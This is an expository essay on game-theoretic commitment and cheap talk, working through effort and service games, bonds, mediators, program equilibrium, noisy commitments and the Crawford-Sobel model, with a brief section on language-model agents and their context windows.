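# Commitment and Cheap Talk Between Agents With and Without Memory

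## The two games and the ideas needed to analyse them

Commitment and cheap talk are two ways for an agent to tell another what it will do. A commitment is a move, made before play begins, that removes one of the agent's options or changes that option's payoff, so that the agent will later do what it said. Cheap talk is messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff, don't bind anyone, and can't be verified by the listener. Both are concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what the others choose.

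Suppose a seller tells a buyer, "I will do careful work." The work comes later, careful work costs the seller more than sloppy work, and no court will step in if the result is poor. How much the buyer should trust this statement depends on what the seller would gain by breaking it, what the buyer would lose, and whether the two will deal with each other again. With numbers for each of these, one can often calculate the answer.

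### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game has players (here the seller and the buyer), a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player likes the outcome, "for whatever reason", as Turocy and von Stengel (2003) put it in their encyclopedia article *Game Theory*.

Mailath (2023), in the graduate textbook *Modeling Strategic Behavior*, discusses the common complaint that people in laboratories do not play as the theory predicts. Mailath replies that the experimenter sets the money, but the subjects may also care about fairness or other things, and a subject who deliberately takes the action that always earns less money is playing some other game. The reply is fair, but if any behaviour can count as evidence of unusual payoffs, the theory becomes hard to refute. In the two games below,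 the numbers stand for everything the players care about. In an experiment they are money or points, so one has to ask what else the subjects want.

A *best response* is an action that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other players. An action is *strictly dominant*, or *dominant* for short, if it gives a higher payoff than every alternative whatever the others do, so a player who has one does not need to predict their choices.

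Most games have no dominant actions, and the standard tool for analysing them is the *Nash equilibrium*, which is a choice for each player such that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. With two players, the pair (a₁*, a₂*) is an equilibrium if u₁(a₁*, a₂*) ≥ u₁(a₁, a₂*) for every action a₁ open to player 1, and the same holds for player 2 with the roles exchanged. Mailath separates two assumptions behind this definition. The first, that each player does the best they can given what they expect of the others, is hard to dispute. The second, that these expectations are correct, is a strong assumption. One way to defend it is to imagine an adviser who publicly predicts how everyone will play. If the players believe a prediction that is not a Nash equilibrium, at least one of them would do better by departing from it.

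John Nash also distinguished cooperative games, in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, from non-cooperative games, in which they can do neither (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*). Despite the name, players in a non-cooperative game may cooperate if it suits them. Nash proposed to analyse negotiation by including its steps as moves in a larger non-cooperative game. A signed contract or a spoken promise can be analysed the same way, by adding the signing or speaking as a stage before play and solving the enlarged game.

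### The effort game

The first game comes from Farrell and Rabin (1996), *Cheap Talk*. Two partners, Susan and Roberto, work on a joint enterprise, and each chooses high or low effort without seeing the other's choice. Susan's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

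If Roberto chooses high effort, Susan gets 7 from high effort and 8 from low effort. If he chooses low effort, she gets 5 from high effort and 6 from low effort. Low effort earns her one point more in either case, so it is her dominant strategy, and because the game is symmetric, it is Roberto's too. Both therefore choose low effort and get 6 each, although they would each have got 7 if both had chosen high effort. This is the only equilibrium, because in every other cell at least one partner could gain a point by switching to low effort.

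Each payoff in the table equals 6, plus 2 if the partner works hard, minus 1 if the player does. The problem is that high effort lowers a player's own payoff by one point while raising the partner's by two. Each player who works hard increases the pair's total, from 12 to 13 to 14, but gets none of the benefit.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example in the field. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, invented it in the spring of 1950 while on leave at Stanford. According to Kuhn and colleagues, he needed an example for a seminar in the psychology department, where he was working because of a shortage of offices. In the usual story, two suspects sit in separate cells, and each does better by testifying against the other, whatever the other does.

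### The service game

In the second game, the seller chooses high or low effort and the buyer decides whether to trust the seller. As in the first game, neither sees the other's choice. The numerical payoffs are listed with the seller's first.

| | Buyer: trust | Buyer: no trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller: high effort** | 1, 1 | −0.8, 0.5 |
| **Seller: low effort** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

These payoffs are one case of the "product choice game" that Pei (2023) uses in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, a theoretical study of sellers who face a stream of customers. In the right-hand column, a buyer who does not trust the seller still gets 0.5 from the seller's effort. This makes sense in one of Pei's examples, where a buyer who trusts the seller buys the high-end version of a product, a buyer who doesn't buys the low-end version, and the seller's effort goes into customer service. Good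 service helps both kinds of customer, but it helps the high-end customer more. Serving the high-end customer well also costs the seller less (0.5 against 0.8), because the high-end version breaks down less often.

Low effort is the seller's dominant strategy. If the buyer trusts, the seller gets 1.5 from low effort and 1 from high effort. If the buyer does not trust, the seller gets 0 from low effort and −0.8 from high effort.

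The buyer has no dominant action. Trusting is better if the seller's effort is high (1 against 0.5), and refusing is better if it is low (0 against −0.5). The choice therefore depends on p, the probability the buyer assigns to high effort. Trusting yields p − 0.5(1 − p) on average and refusing yields 0.5p, so trusting is better when p is above one half. The opening question then becomes whether the words "I will do careful work" can change the buyer's choice by raising p from below one half to above it.

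In a single play with these payoffs, p should be zero. A buyer who knows the seller's payoffs and expects the seller to act on them foresees low effort and refuses. Both get 0, though trust and high effort would have given each 1. The buyer has to predict the seller's choice to make their own, whereas in the effort game Susan could work out her choice from her own payoffs alone.

Turocy and von Stengel tell a similar story about an internet provider and a customer who cannot write the quality of service into the contract in a verifiable form. Their game differs from their prisoner's dilemma in a single payoff. Changing one payoff would also turn the game here into a prisoner's dilemma. If the buyer's 0.5 were anything above 1, refusing would be the buyer's better choice even against a hard-working seller.

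That one number changes who is tempted to let the other down. In the effort game, both players are tempted. Even if Susan were certain that Roberto would work hard, she would gain a point by slacking. In the service game, only the seller can gain by letting the other down. A buyer who was certain of high effort would want to trust without any promise, penalty or reward. The only difficulties are the seller's conduct and the buyer's belief about it.

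### Threats and promises that come due

Often one player moves after seeing what another has done, and Nash equilibrium then allows some strange outcomes. Mailath illustrates this with a firm deciding whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent, the firm already in the market, gets 4. If it enters, the incumbent can fight, which gives the entrant −1 and the incumbent 1, or accommodate, which gives the entrant 1 and the incumbent 2.

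In one Nash equilibrium, the entrant comes in and the incumbent accommodates. In another, the incumbent plans to fight and the entrant stays out. The second is an equilibrium because the entrant would get −1 instead of 0 by entering against a firm that will fight, and planning to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff if nobody enters. But if the entrant did come in, the incumbent would accommodate, getting 2 rather than the 1 it would get from fighting, so the threat is empty and the entrant should ignore it.

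Reinhard Selten's remedy was a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium. A *subgame* is what remains of a game from a point at which everyone knows what has happened so far. A *strategy* names an action for every point at which the player might have to move. A set of strategies is *subgame perfect* if it forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In short games, one finds such strategies by working backwards from the last move. In *Award ceremony speech*, which presented the 1994 economics prize to Nash, Selten and John Harsanyi, Mäler said that this condition excludes empty threats and promises. A threat or promise is empty if carrying it out would not be worthwhile when the time comes.

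The same reasoning applies to the seller if the buyer decides first and the seller then chooses how hard to work, knowing whether the buyer has trusted. Once trusted, the seller gets 1 from high effort and 1.5 from low effort, so the seller will not want to keep a promise to work hard. The buyer foresees this and refuses, exactly as before. A promise by Roberto to match Susan's effort fails for the same reason. Once she has worked hard, he gets 7 from matching her and 8 from slacking.

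Working backwards has its own weakness. In a short "centipede" game of Mailath's, the first player can stop at once and take 1, leaving the second with 0, or pass the move. The second player can then stop and take 10, leaving the first with 0, or pass the move back. If she passes, the first player chooses between 100 for himself with 1 for her, and 10 for himself with 1,000 for her. Under backward reasoning, the first player should stop immediately. But if he passes, the second player has just seen him make a move that the reasoning ruled out, and it is not obvious why she should keep relying on it to predict him. The problem grows with the number of moves, but it hardly affects the seller's promise, which the seller can test by comparing two numbers.

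### Playing more than once

Everything so far concerns a *one-shot game*, in which the players meet once and no record is carried forward. In a *repeated game*, they play the same game, now called the stage game, round after round. The *history* at any round is the list of actions the players have taken in all earlier rounds. The effort game has four possible outcomes per round, so there are 4 possible histories after one round, 16 after two and 1,024 after five. A strategy for the repeated game specifies an action, such as "low effort", for every possible history. One example of a strategy is "high effort until the other slacks, then low effort".

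The players do not know which round will be the last. After each round, another follows with *continuation probability* δ (delta); otherwise the game ends. Frechette and Yuksel (2016) describe this as the standard way to run such games in the laboratory, with δ fixed and known to the subjects. The expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, so a game with δ = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average. It has about a 66 per cent chance of reaching a fifth round.

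Because a payoff t rounds from now arrives only with probability δ raised to the power t, δ also serves as the weight on future payoffs. Mailath writes a player's payoff from the whole game as (1 − δ) times the weighted sum of the stage payoffs. Multiplying by (1 − δ) converts the sum to a per-round figure, so a player who earns 7 in every round has a payoff of 7 whatever δ is. Mailath interprets δ as impatience, while Pei interprets it as the chance of another round. The sums are the same under both interpretations, but people may respond differently to the two, and this is one of the things Frechette and Yuksel set out to test.

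Studies differ in whether the same players meet in every round and in how much of the past players can see. Susan and Roberto might face each other every time, while a seller typically meets a new buyer in each round, who cares only about the present purchase. In Mailath's basic model, every player observes every past action. In Pei's, a buyer learns only how often the seller chose each action over the last few rounds, but not in what order.

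### Language-model agents

Some of the agents that now play these games in experiments are computer programs built on language models, which are systems trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. In a *language-model agent*, the model chooses messages and actions based on the text it is given. To have such an agent play the effort game, an experimenter writes out the rules and payoffs, adds whatever the agent should know about earlier rounds, and asks for a choice. The surrounding program reads the choice from the reply, works out the payoffs and writes the text for the next round.

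The *context window* is all the text that the model can draw on while it produces a reply, including the reply itself. *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, defines the term this way and compares the window to a "working memory", separate from the text used in training. The guide gives window sizes of up to 200,000 or a million tokens (words or pieces of words). At each new turn in a conversation, the window normally holds all the earlier turns, along with anything the agent has looked up, say in a file of notes.

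An agent of this kind knows only what its training and the text in its window supply. Training may well let it recognise the effort game as a prisoner's dilemma, but it can learn that this particular partner slacked in the last round only from the text. A human player would remember that unaided, whereas somebody has to decide to include it in the agent's text. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest turns as new ones arrive, and developers can have a long conversation condensed into a summary. In the edition of the guide that covers Claude Opus 4.6, the model's private reasoning from earlier turns is also dropped once the user writes again, so an agent might read its own promise without the reasoning that led to it. Even when a fact is in the window, the model may not use it well. In a later edition, Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the text grows.

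## What makes a commitment binding

In the service game, the seller ends up with 0 because the seller can still slack after the buyer has decided to trust. A seller who could not slack would earn 1. The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining around cases like this, in which people gain by giving up some of their freedom. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) called the tactic a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice", and later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled having the idea in graduate school and then seeing it at work during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

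In his main example, a buyer wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller knows this. Insisting on $16,000 achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now gain him $3,000 and cost him $5,000, so he won't do it, and he only has to show the seller the bet to prove this. Any forfeit above $4,000 would have worked, since he could not gain more than that by paying over $16,000.

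The bet changes the buyer's payoffs, which makes the negotiation a different game. Every commitment changes the game in some way, and it is worth making if the agent who makes it earns more in the equilibrium of the new game than in that of the original.

### Ways to change the game

The simplest way to make a commitment binding is to remove the action that would break it. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying the driver does not control the lock, which makes it pointless to threaten the driver. A bond leaves the action available but puts a price on it, as the house buyer's bet does. An enforceable contract does the same through a court. Schelling points out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. It is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company they could not sue.

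A party can commit itself by delegating the choice to an agent. The agent may have instructions that nobody can change in time, like a negotiator whose board has authorised $16,000 and will not meet again for months. Or the agent may have different incentives from the party it represents. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

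Finally, an agent can act first and let the other respond. If the buyer sees the seller's work before deciding, the buyer trusts after high effort and refuses after low effort. The seller then gets 1 from high effort and 0 from low effort, so it works hard. Acting first doesn't help in the effort game, because Roberto does better by slacking whatever he has seen Susan do.

### Which statements need binding

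A statement of the form "if you do this, I will do that" needs no commitment if the speaker would want to carry it out anyway. It only informs the listener. Game theorists call such a statement a *warning* if it announces something the listener would dislike, and an *assurance* if it announces something welcome. A *threat* or a *promise*, in the strict sense, announces an action that the speaker would rather not take when the time comes, so the speaker has to change their own incentives to be believed.

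In the service game, a buyer who says "I'll refuse if I see sloppy work" gives a warning, and one who says "I'll trust you if I see careful work" gives an assurance. A seller who says "I will do careful work" makes a promise, because the seller gives up half a point by keeping it once the buyer trusts.

Suppose Susan tells Roberto that she will match whatever he does. If he slacks, she would want to slack too, so that part is a warning. But she would also rather slack if he works hard, so saying she will work hard then is a promise, and it is the only part she has to bind herself to. Schelling notes that in other games a player must bind themselves to both a threat of harm if the other player makes one choice and a promise of restraint if they make the other.

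He also separates threats from promises by who can release the speaker. The house buyer makes his commitment to a third party, because it would be worthless if the seller could cancel it. A promise is a commitment to the other party in the bargain, who wants it kept.

### One-sided commitments and bonds

If the seller in the service game can commit to high effort whatever the buyer does, the buyer's best response is to trust, and the seller's payoff rises from 0 to 1. This is the seller's *commitment payoff*, the most they can earn by publicly binding themselves to a fixed action. If the seller instead commits to a lottery in which they work hard with probability just above one half, the buyer still trusts, and the seller averages almost 1.25. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that a player who can commit to such a lottery does at least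 as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. But the buyer would have to check the odds, and seeing the work is not enough to do that.

A bond can make a commitment binding without removing an option. Suppose the seller deposits B and forfeits it after low effort. If the buyer trusts, the seller gets 1.5 − B from low effort and 1 from careful work, so careful work is the better choice when B is above 0.5. A bond of that size is enough to bind the seller if the buyer decides first and the seller sees the decision.

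A bond of 0.6 is not quite enough if the buyer and seller choose at the same time. A seller who expects the buyer to refuse compares a payoff of −B from slacking, where B is the bond, with −0.8 from high effort, and so would rather lose a bond of 0.6 than work hard. There are then two pure-strategy equilibria (equilibria in which neither player randomises). In one, the seller works hard and the buyer trusts. In the other, the seller slacks, the buyer refuses and the seller forfeits the bond. High effort is the seller's dominant strategy only if the bond is above 0.8. The only equilibrium is then high effort and trust, and the seller never loses the bond.

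All this requires someone who can verify effort. Schelling says that when nobody can, the parties have to tie the payment to something visible. For example, a firm may pay its salespeople a commission on sales because it cannot measure how hard they try.

In the effort game, an unconditional commitment hurts the person who makes it. If Susan binds herself to high effort, Roberto slacks and gets 8, while she gets 5, one point less than she would get without the commitment.

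Bonds have the same problem. Slacking gains a player one point whatever the partner does, so a bond slightly above 1 makes high effort dominant. If both partners post one, both work hard and get 7. But if each decides separately whether to post, that decision is itself a prisoner's dilemma. If Roberto has posted, Susan gets 7 by posting and 8 by not posting. If he hasn't, she gets 5 by posting and 6 by not posting, the same payoffs as in the original game. A bond that takes effect only if the partner posts one too solves this. Susan then gets 7 if both post, and if Roberto doesn't, her bond lapses and she gets the usual 6.

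### Commitments that depend on other commitments

A conditional bond of this kind is a simple *conditional commitment*, a commitment to a rule that depends on what the other party does or has committed to do. Two such rules can be incompatible, or they can leave the outcome undetermined. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If both partners in the effort game commit to matching the other's action, they can follow their rules by both making high effort or both making low effort, so the rules don't determine which will happen.

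Their solution is to let each commitment depend on the other party's commitment, not on the resulting action. They illustrate it with a divorcing couple who can each hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer and is otherwise aggressive. The lawyers know each other's type, so every pairing leads to a definite result.

A *mediator* achieves the same result through one trusted party. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a party that plays for agents who ask it to, by rules everyone knows beforehand, but cannot force anything on agents who play for themselves. In the effort game, the mediator could choose high effort for both partners if both delegate, and low effort for a partner who delegates alone.

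| | Roberto: delegate | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Susan: delegate** | 7, 7 | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |
| **Susan: high effort** | 5, 8 | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan: low effort** | 6, 6 | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Delegating never gives Susan less than either of her other actions, and it gives her more if Roberto also delegates. Both partners slacking is still an equilibrium, because neither gains by being the only one to delegate.

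With a *contract*, the players agree to pay each other amounts that depend on their actions. Suppose Susan and Roberto sign a contract under which anyone who slacks while the other works hard pays the other 1.5. A lone slacker then gets 6.5 instead of 8, and the partner gets 6.5 instead of 5. High effort is now dominant for both, as it would be with any payment above 1.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also tests these devices on language models, brings the theory together in one theorem. If every player prefers some combination of actions to a Nash equilibrium of the game, a suitable mediator or contract can support the preferred payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Cooperation is then possible but, as the table shows, not certain.

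### When each side writes its own promises

The contract above needed two signatures. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, showed that players who can make binding offers on their own can still fail to reach a good outcome, even though each could pay the other to cooperate. This can happen even when everyone knows the payoffs and contracts cost nothing.

In the working-paper version, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) give an example in which two people can each contribute to a shared good. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4. Both would contribute if each promised the other 2 points for doing so. But if one player has made this promise, the other does better by promising to give that player slightly more than 1 point for every contribution, *whoever makes it*. This makes the first player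 contribute. It also means the second player would give up points by contributing, which cancels the incentive created by the first player's promise. The second player therefore contributes nothing and nets almost 3.

Jackson and Wilkie define a player's *solo payoff* as the most that player could get if no one else could make offers. They prove that when two players make definite (not randomised) offers, an outcome can be an equilibrium only if it gives each player at least their solo payoff. In this game each solo payoff is 3, but the players' combined payoff is never more than 4, so no outcome meets this condition.

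One-sided offers can only just sustain cooperation in the effort game. Susan could pay Roberto just over a point to work hard, slack herself, and get almost 7. She also gets 7 if they both work hard, so she gains nothing by manipulating him, and mutual high effort survives as an equilibrium. If a lone slacker got 8.1 instead of 8, either player could get almost 7.1 by making such an offer, and mutual high effort would no longer be an equilibrium. A contract that needs both signatures would still sustain cooperation after that change.

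### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can make conditional commitments without a mediator or a court. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the two programs' texts are identical and defects otherwise.

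Susan and Roberto can each submit a program that chooses high effort if the other player's program has the same text as its own, and low effort otherwise. If both submit it, both programs choose high effort and each player gets 7. If Roberto submits anything else, Susan's program chooses low effort and he gets at most 6. Neither can gain by switching, so mutual high effort is an equilibrium of a game they play only once. Because the program compares texts instead of predicting what the other will do, it avoids the endless loop that would start if each program had to compute the other's decision before making its own.

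The drawback is that the program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so two programmers who have the same idea but write it differently will both slack. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that can also cooperate with programs written differently. With a small probability ε it cooperates outright, and otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. The chance of cooperating outright keeps the chain of simulations from running forever. In the effort game, if Roberto's program works hard with probability r, he earns 6 + 2ε + r(1 − 2ε) against this program. As long as ε is below one half, he does best with r = 1, however he writes his code. But according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025), programs of this type cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's general theorem unless they share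 a source of randomness.

### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai and colleagues studied how much conditional commitments could achieve in principle. For every two-player game with finitely many actions, they construct a set of commitment devices that makes every *feasible and individually rational* payoff pair the result of a Nash equilibrium of the game with devices. A payoff pair is feasible if some lottery over the game's outcomes gives those payoffs on average. It is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as they could secure against an opponent trying to minimize their payoff, which is 6 in the effort game.

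Every pair of devices must lead to a definite action for each player, which rules out the two shops' advertisements. The devices must also be voluntary, meaning that each player can decline to commit and choose an action directly, and the other player's device can't depend on which action that is.

In the proof, a player's device has three parts: the name of a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both players name the same lottery, the fractional part of the sum of their numbers decides the draw. As long as one player picks a number at random, the other cannot influence the result. If the players name different lotteries, each plays their fallback action, which is chosen to hold the other to their minimum payoff.

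Because the programs share a lottery, this theorem covers more payoffs than Tennenholtz's, in which they randomise separately. Suppose each side in a dispute can fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, they get nothing. Players who randomise independently, each with the same probability of fighting, can average at most 3⅛ each, because they sometimes both fight or both give way. If a shared coin toss decides who gives way, each averages 5.

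The theorem supports many outcomes. In the effort game, these include payoffs of 7 for each partner, 6 for each, and 7.5 for Susan with 6 for Roberto. The players still have to settle on one. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a real-estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect the two to agree on a contract by talking, so cheap talk is useful even where binding contracts exist. They also concede that their devices are mathematical constructs that may have no natural counterpart. The basic theorem assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, and *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to players with private information.

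### Commitments that the other party cannot see clearly

A commitment influences the other party only if they know about it. Schelling imagines two bargainers who commit themselves by letter. If the letters cross in the post, both are bound to incompatible demands and there is no sale.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, raised a more surprising objection. Suppose the seller chooses effort first, and the buyer sees a signal of that effort that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. High effort and trust cannot be a pure-strategy equilibrium. A buyer who is certain that the seller works hard will put a bad signal down to error and trust anyway, so the seller can slack and take 1.5. The only pure-strategy equilibrium is low effort and refusal, and the seller loses the advantage of moving first, however small the chance of error.

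Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players randomise. In the service game, suppose the seller works hard 99 per cent of the time. After a bad signal, the buyer is then equally likely to be facing a slacking seller or a hard-working one, and so is indifferent between trusting and refusing. If the buyer trusts after a bad signal about 66 per cent of the time, the seller is indifferent between working hard and slacking, and neither can gain by changing strategy. The seller earns about 0.994 on average, almost the full commitment payoff.

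This restores the value of commitment, but the equilibrium is fragile because the buyer has to randomise in a precise proportion with no incentive to do so. In another mixed equilibrium, the seller works hard 1 per cent of the time and earns less than 0.01. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory of equilibrium selection that favours the outcome close to full commitment. Schlag and Oechssler (2000), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, simulated how players might learn and found that many learning processes lead to the outcome in which the first mover has no advantage.

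Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction that commitment loses its value when followers observe it with noise. Their subjects were students in Berlin. A leader who committed to an aggressive choice could earn 4.80 if the follower gave way, compared with 3.20 in the equilibrium of the simultaneous game. With 1 per cent noise, 13 of 20 leaders chose to commit in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10 per cent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Commitment therefore kept its value, contrary to the prediction. The followers also departed from the mixed equilibrium, which required them to give way between 37 and 49 per cent of the time when the signal showed that the leader had not committed. The paper's table of results shows that they did so in only 11 of 66 cases. They mostly acted as if the signal were accurate, which was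 enough to make committing worthwhile.

The cost of observing a move can matter as much as noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that if a follower must pay even a little to observe the leader's move, the leader does no better than if the move were hidden. A buyer who expects careful work has no reason to pay for an inspection, and the seller knows the buyer won't inspect. *The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that commitment regains its value if players occasionally make mistakes.

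### Commitments that can be undone

Even a commitment that everyone can see may not last. Schelling notes that in the house sale, the seller could offer the person holding the buyer's bet a small sum to cancel it. The holder may well accept, because if the bet stands, the buyer won't pay more than $16,000 and the holder collects nothing.

Whether a bond is binding depends partly on who receives it if it is forfeited. If a third party would collect the seller's bond in the service game, then once the buyer has trusted the seller, the seller can offer the third party 0.1 to waive the bond, slack, and keep 1.4 instead of 1. The seller and the third party both gain at the buyer's expense. This deal isn't possible if the bond goes to the buyer. The seller gains only 0.5 from slacking while the buyer loses 1.5, so the seller can't offer enough for the buyer to waive the bond.

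Many real commitments are only partly binding, because their maker can back out by accepting a loss. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models bargainers who can retreat from their demands but take a loss with each concession. They either agree at once or hold out with incompatible demands until one of them accepts this loss and concedes.

The worst case for the listener is a commitment its maker can secretly undo, such as a program its owner can swap after the other side has read it. Suppose the seller posts a bond of 0.9, and the buyer thinks the seller can secretly take it back with probability q. The seller will slack if the bond is gone and work hard if it isn't, so the buyer trusts if q is below one half. The same threshold applies if Susan might swap her program, because Roberto expects 7 − 2q from submitting the matching program and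 6 from slacking. If q is 1, the bond and the program change nobody's payoffs, and the buyer has no more reason to trust than if the seller had only said "I will do careful work."

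## When costless words carry information

A seller who only says "I will do careful work" has given up no options and changed no payoffs. The statement may still matter, because the buyer may act on it. Farrell and Rabin think that people who dismiss cheap talk confuse the direct effect of the words on payoffs with the effect of the listener's response. A listener who believes something false will make a mistake, and if the mistake also hurts the speaker, the speaker has a reason to tell the truth.

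### What makes talk cheap

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable". Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, defines "costless" formally. Each player's payoff is u(t, s, a), where t is what the speaker knows, s is the message and a is the listener's action. Talk is costless if changing s does not change u for any fixed t and a.

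An example from Farrell and Rabin distinguishes cheap talk from related concepts. A company, Rayco, can offer Sally a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while Rayco thinks the two are equally likely. Sally's payoff is listed first.

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| **Sally has high ability** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Sally has low ability** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

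Sally can tell Rayco her ability, and she has no reason to lie, because the job that suits Rayco also suits her. But suppose the demanding job pays better and nobody can monitor performance, so that a low-ability Sally would get a payoff of 2 from it. She would then claim high ability whatever her actual ability, and Rayco would learn nothing.

A *costly signal* could help Rayco learn Sally's ability. Suppose Sally can take a useless course that lowers her payoff by 1.5 points. Getting the demanding job is worth 2 extra points to her if her ability is high but only 1 if it is low, so she would take the course only if her ability is high. Rayco can therefore trust the certificate, although the course uses up most of Sally's gain from the job. In Michael Spence's model, the best known of this kind, the signal is education, which able workers find easier to acquire.

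Verifiable evidence differs from cheap talk because the speaker can withhold it but can't fake it. In Sobel's example, a pianist can play to prove that she has at least a certain level of skill, but she can't prove that she isn't better. If everyone agrees that more skill is better, the best pianists will perform. Listeners will then think less of anyone who stays silent, so the next best will perform too, and so on down the scale. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theories of direct communication assume either this kind of evidence or cheap talk.

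Sally's ability is *private information*. She knows it, Rayco doesn't, and talking can't change it. The seller's promise of careful work is about an *intention*. The seller hasn't yet chosen whether to work carefully, and the buyer's reaction to the promise may affect that choice.

### A speaker who wants to exaggerate

In one version of the job example, Sally's interests match Rayco's, and in the other she has a reason to make the same claim whatever the truth. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models the cases in between, where a speaker wants the listener's conclusion to be roughly right but somewhat biased.

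Suppose a public project needs an amount of money t between 0 and 1. An engineer knows t, but a minister knows only that every value is equally likely. The engineer sends a message and the minister then spends an amount a. The minister's loss is (a − t)², so the minister wants to spend exactly t. The engineer's loss is (a − t − b)², where b is the engineer's bias. With b = 0.1, the engineer always wants the minister to spend 0.1 more than the project needs.

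The minister can't trust exact figures from the engineer here. If the minister took the engineer's number at face value, the engineer would add 0.1 to it. If the minister subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the engineer would add 0.2. However much the minister subtracted, the engineer would add 0.1 more than that.

Vague statements can survive. Suppose the engineer says only "low" when t is below some cutoff c and "high" when it is above. After "low", the minister knows that t lies between 0 and c, and the best response is the middle of that range, c/2. After "high", it is (1 + c)/2. An engineer whose t is exactly c wants spending of c + 0.1, and must like the two responses equally. Otherwise engineers with t just to one side of the cutoff would want to switch messages. So c + 0.1 must lie halfway between the responses:

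c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = (1 + 2c)/4

This gives c = 0.3, and the minister spends 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". The engineer at the cutoff wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so the condition holds. An engineer with t = 0.2 wants 0.3 and would exaggerate a little if possible, but the only way to exaggerate is to say "high", which leads to spending of 0.65. That is 0.35 too much, while "low" leads to spending that is only 0.15 too little, so the engineer tells the truth.

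A third message would not fit. The same calculation at any cutoff shows that each range must be 4b (here 0.4) wider than the one below it. Three ranges would need a total width of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the total available is only 1. Three ranges would fit if the bias fell to 0.05. At a bias of 0.25 or more, not even two would fit, and talk would convey nothing.

Talking helps both parties. Without it, the minister would spend 0.5 and have an average loss of about 0.083. With the two messages, this loss falls to 0.031, and the engineer's average loss falls from 0.093 to 0.041. But if the engineer could commit to reporting t exactly, the minister's loss would be zero and the engineer's would be 0.01. The engineer would therefore gain by committing not to exaggerate, as the seller in the service game would gain by committing not to slack.

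Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form in a much wider class of cases, with the speaker in effect reporting only which range the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct version, but the theorem stands. There is less experimental evidence. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) cites one study that found some support for the prediction that messages become less informative as the parties' interests diverge.

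### Why anyone should listen

Even when Sally has no reason to lie, there is an equilibrium in which Rayco ignores her. Sally may as well say anything if Rayco isn't listening, and Rayco has no reason to listen if what she says is unrelated to her ability. Rayco then gives her the undemanding job, because it yields 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and every cheap-talk game has one.

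Payoffs alone can't rule out an equilibrium in which messages are ignored, because every message costs the same. They also can't determine what the words mean. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a worker, Sally, could say "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, provided her employer, Rayco, understood the code.

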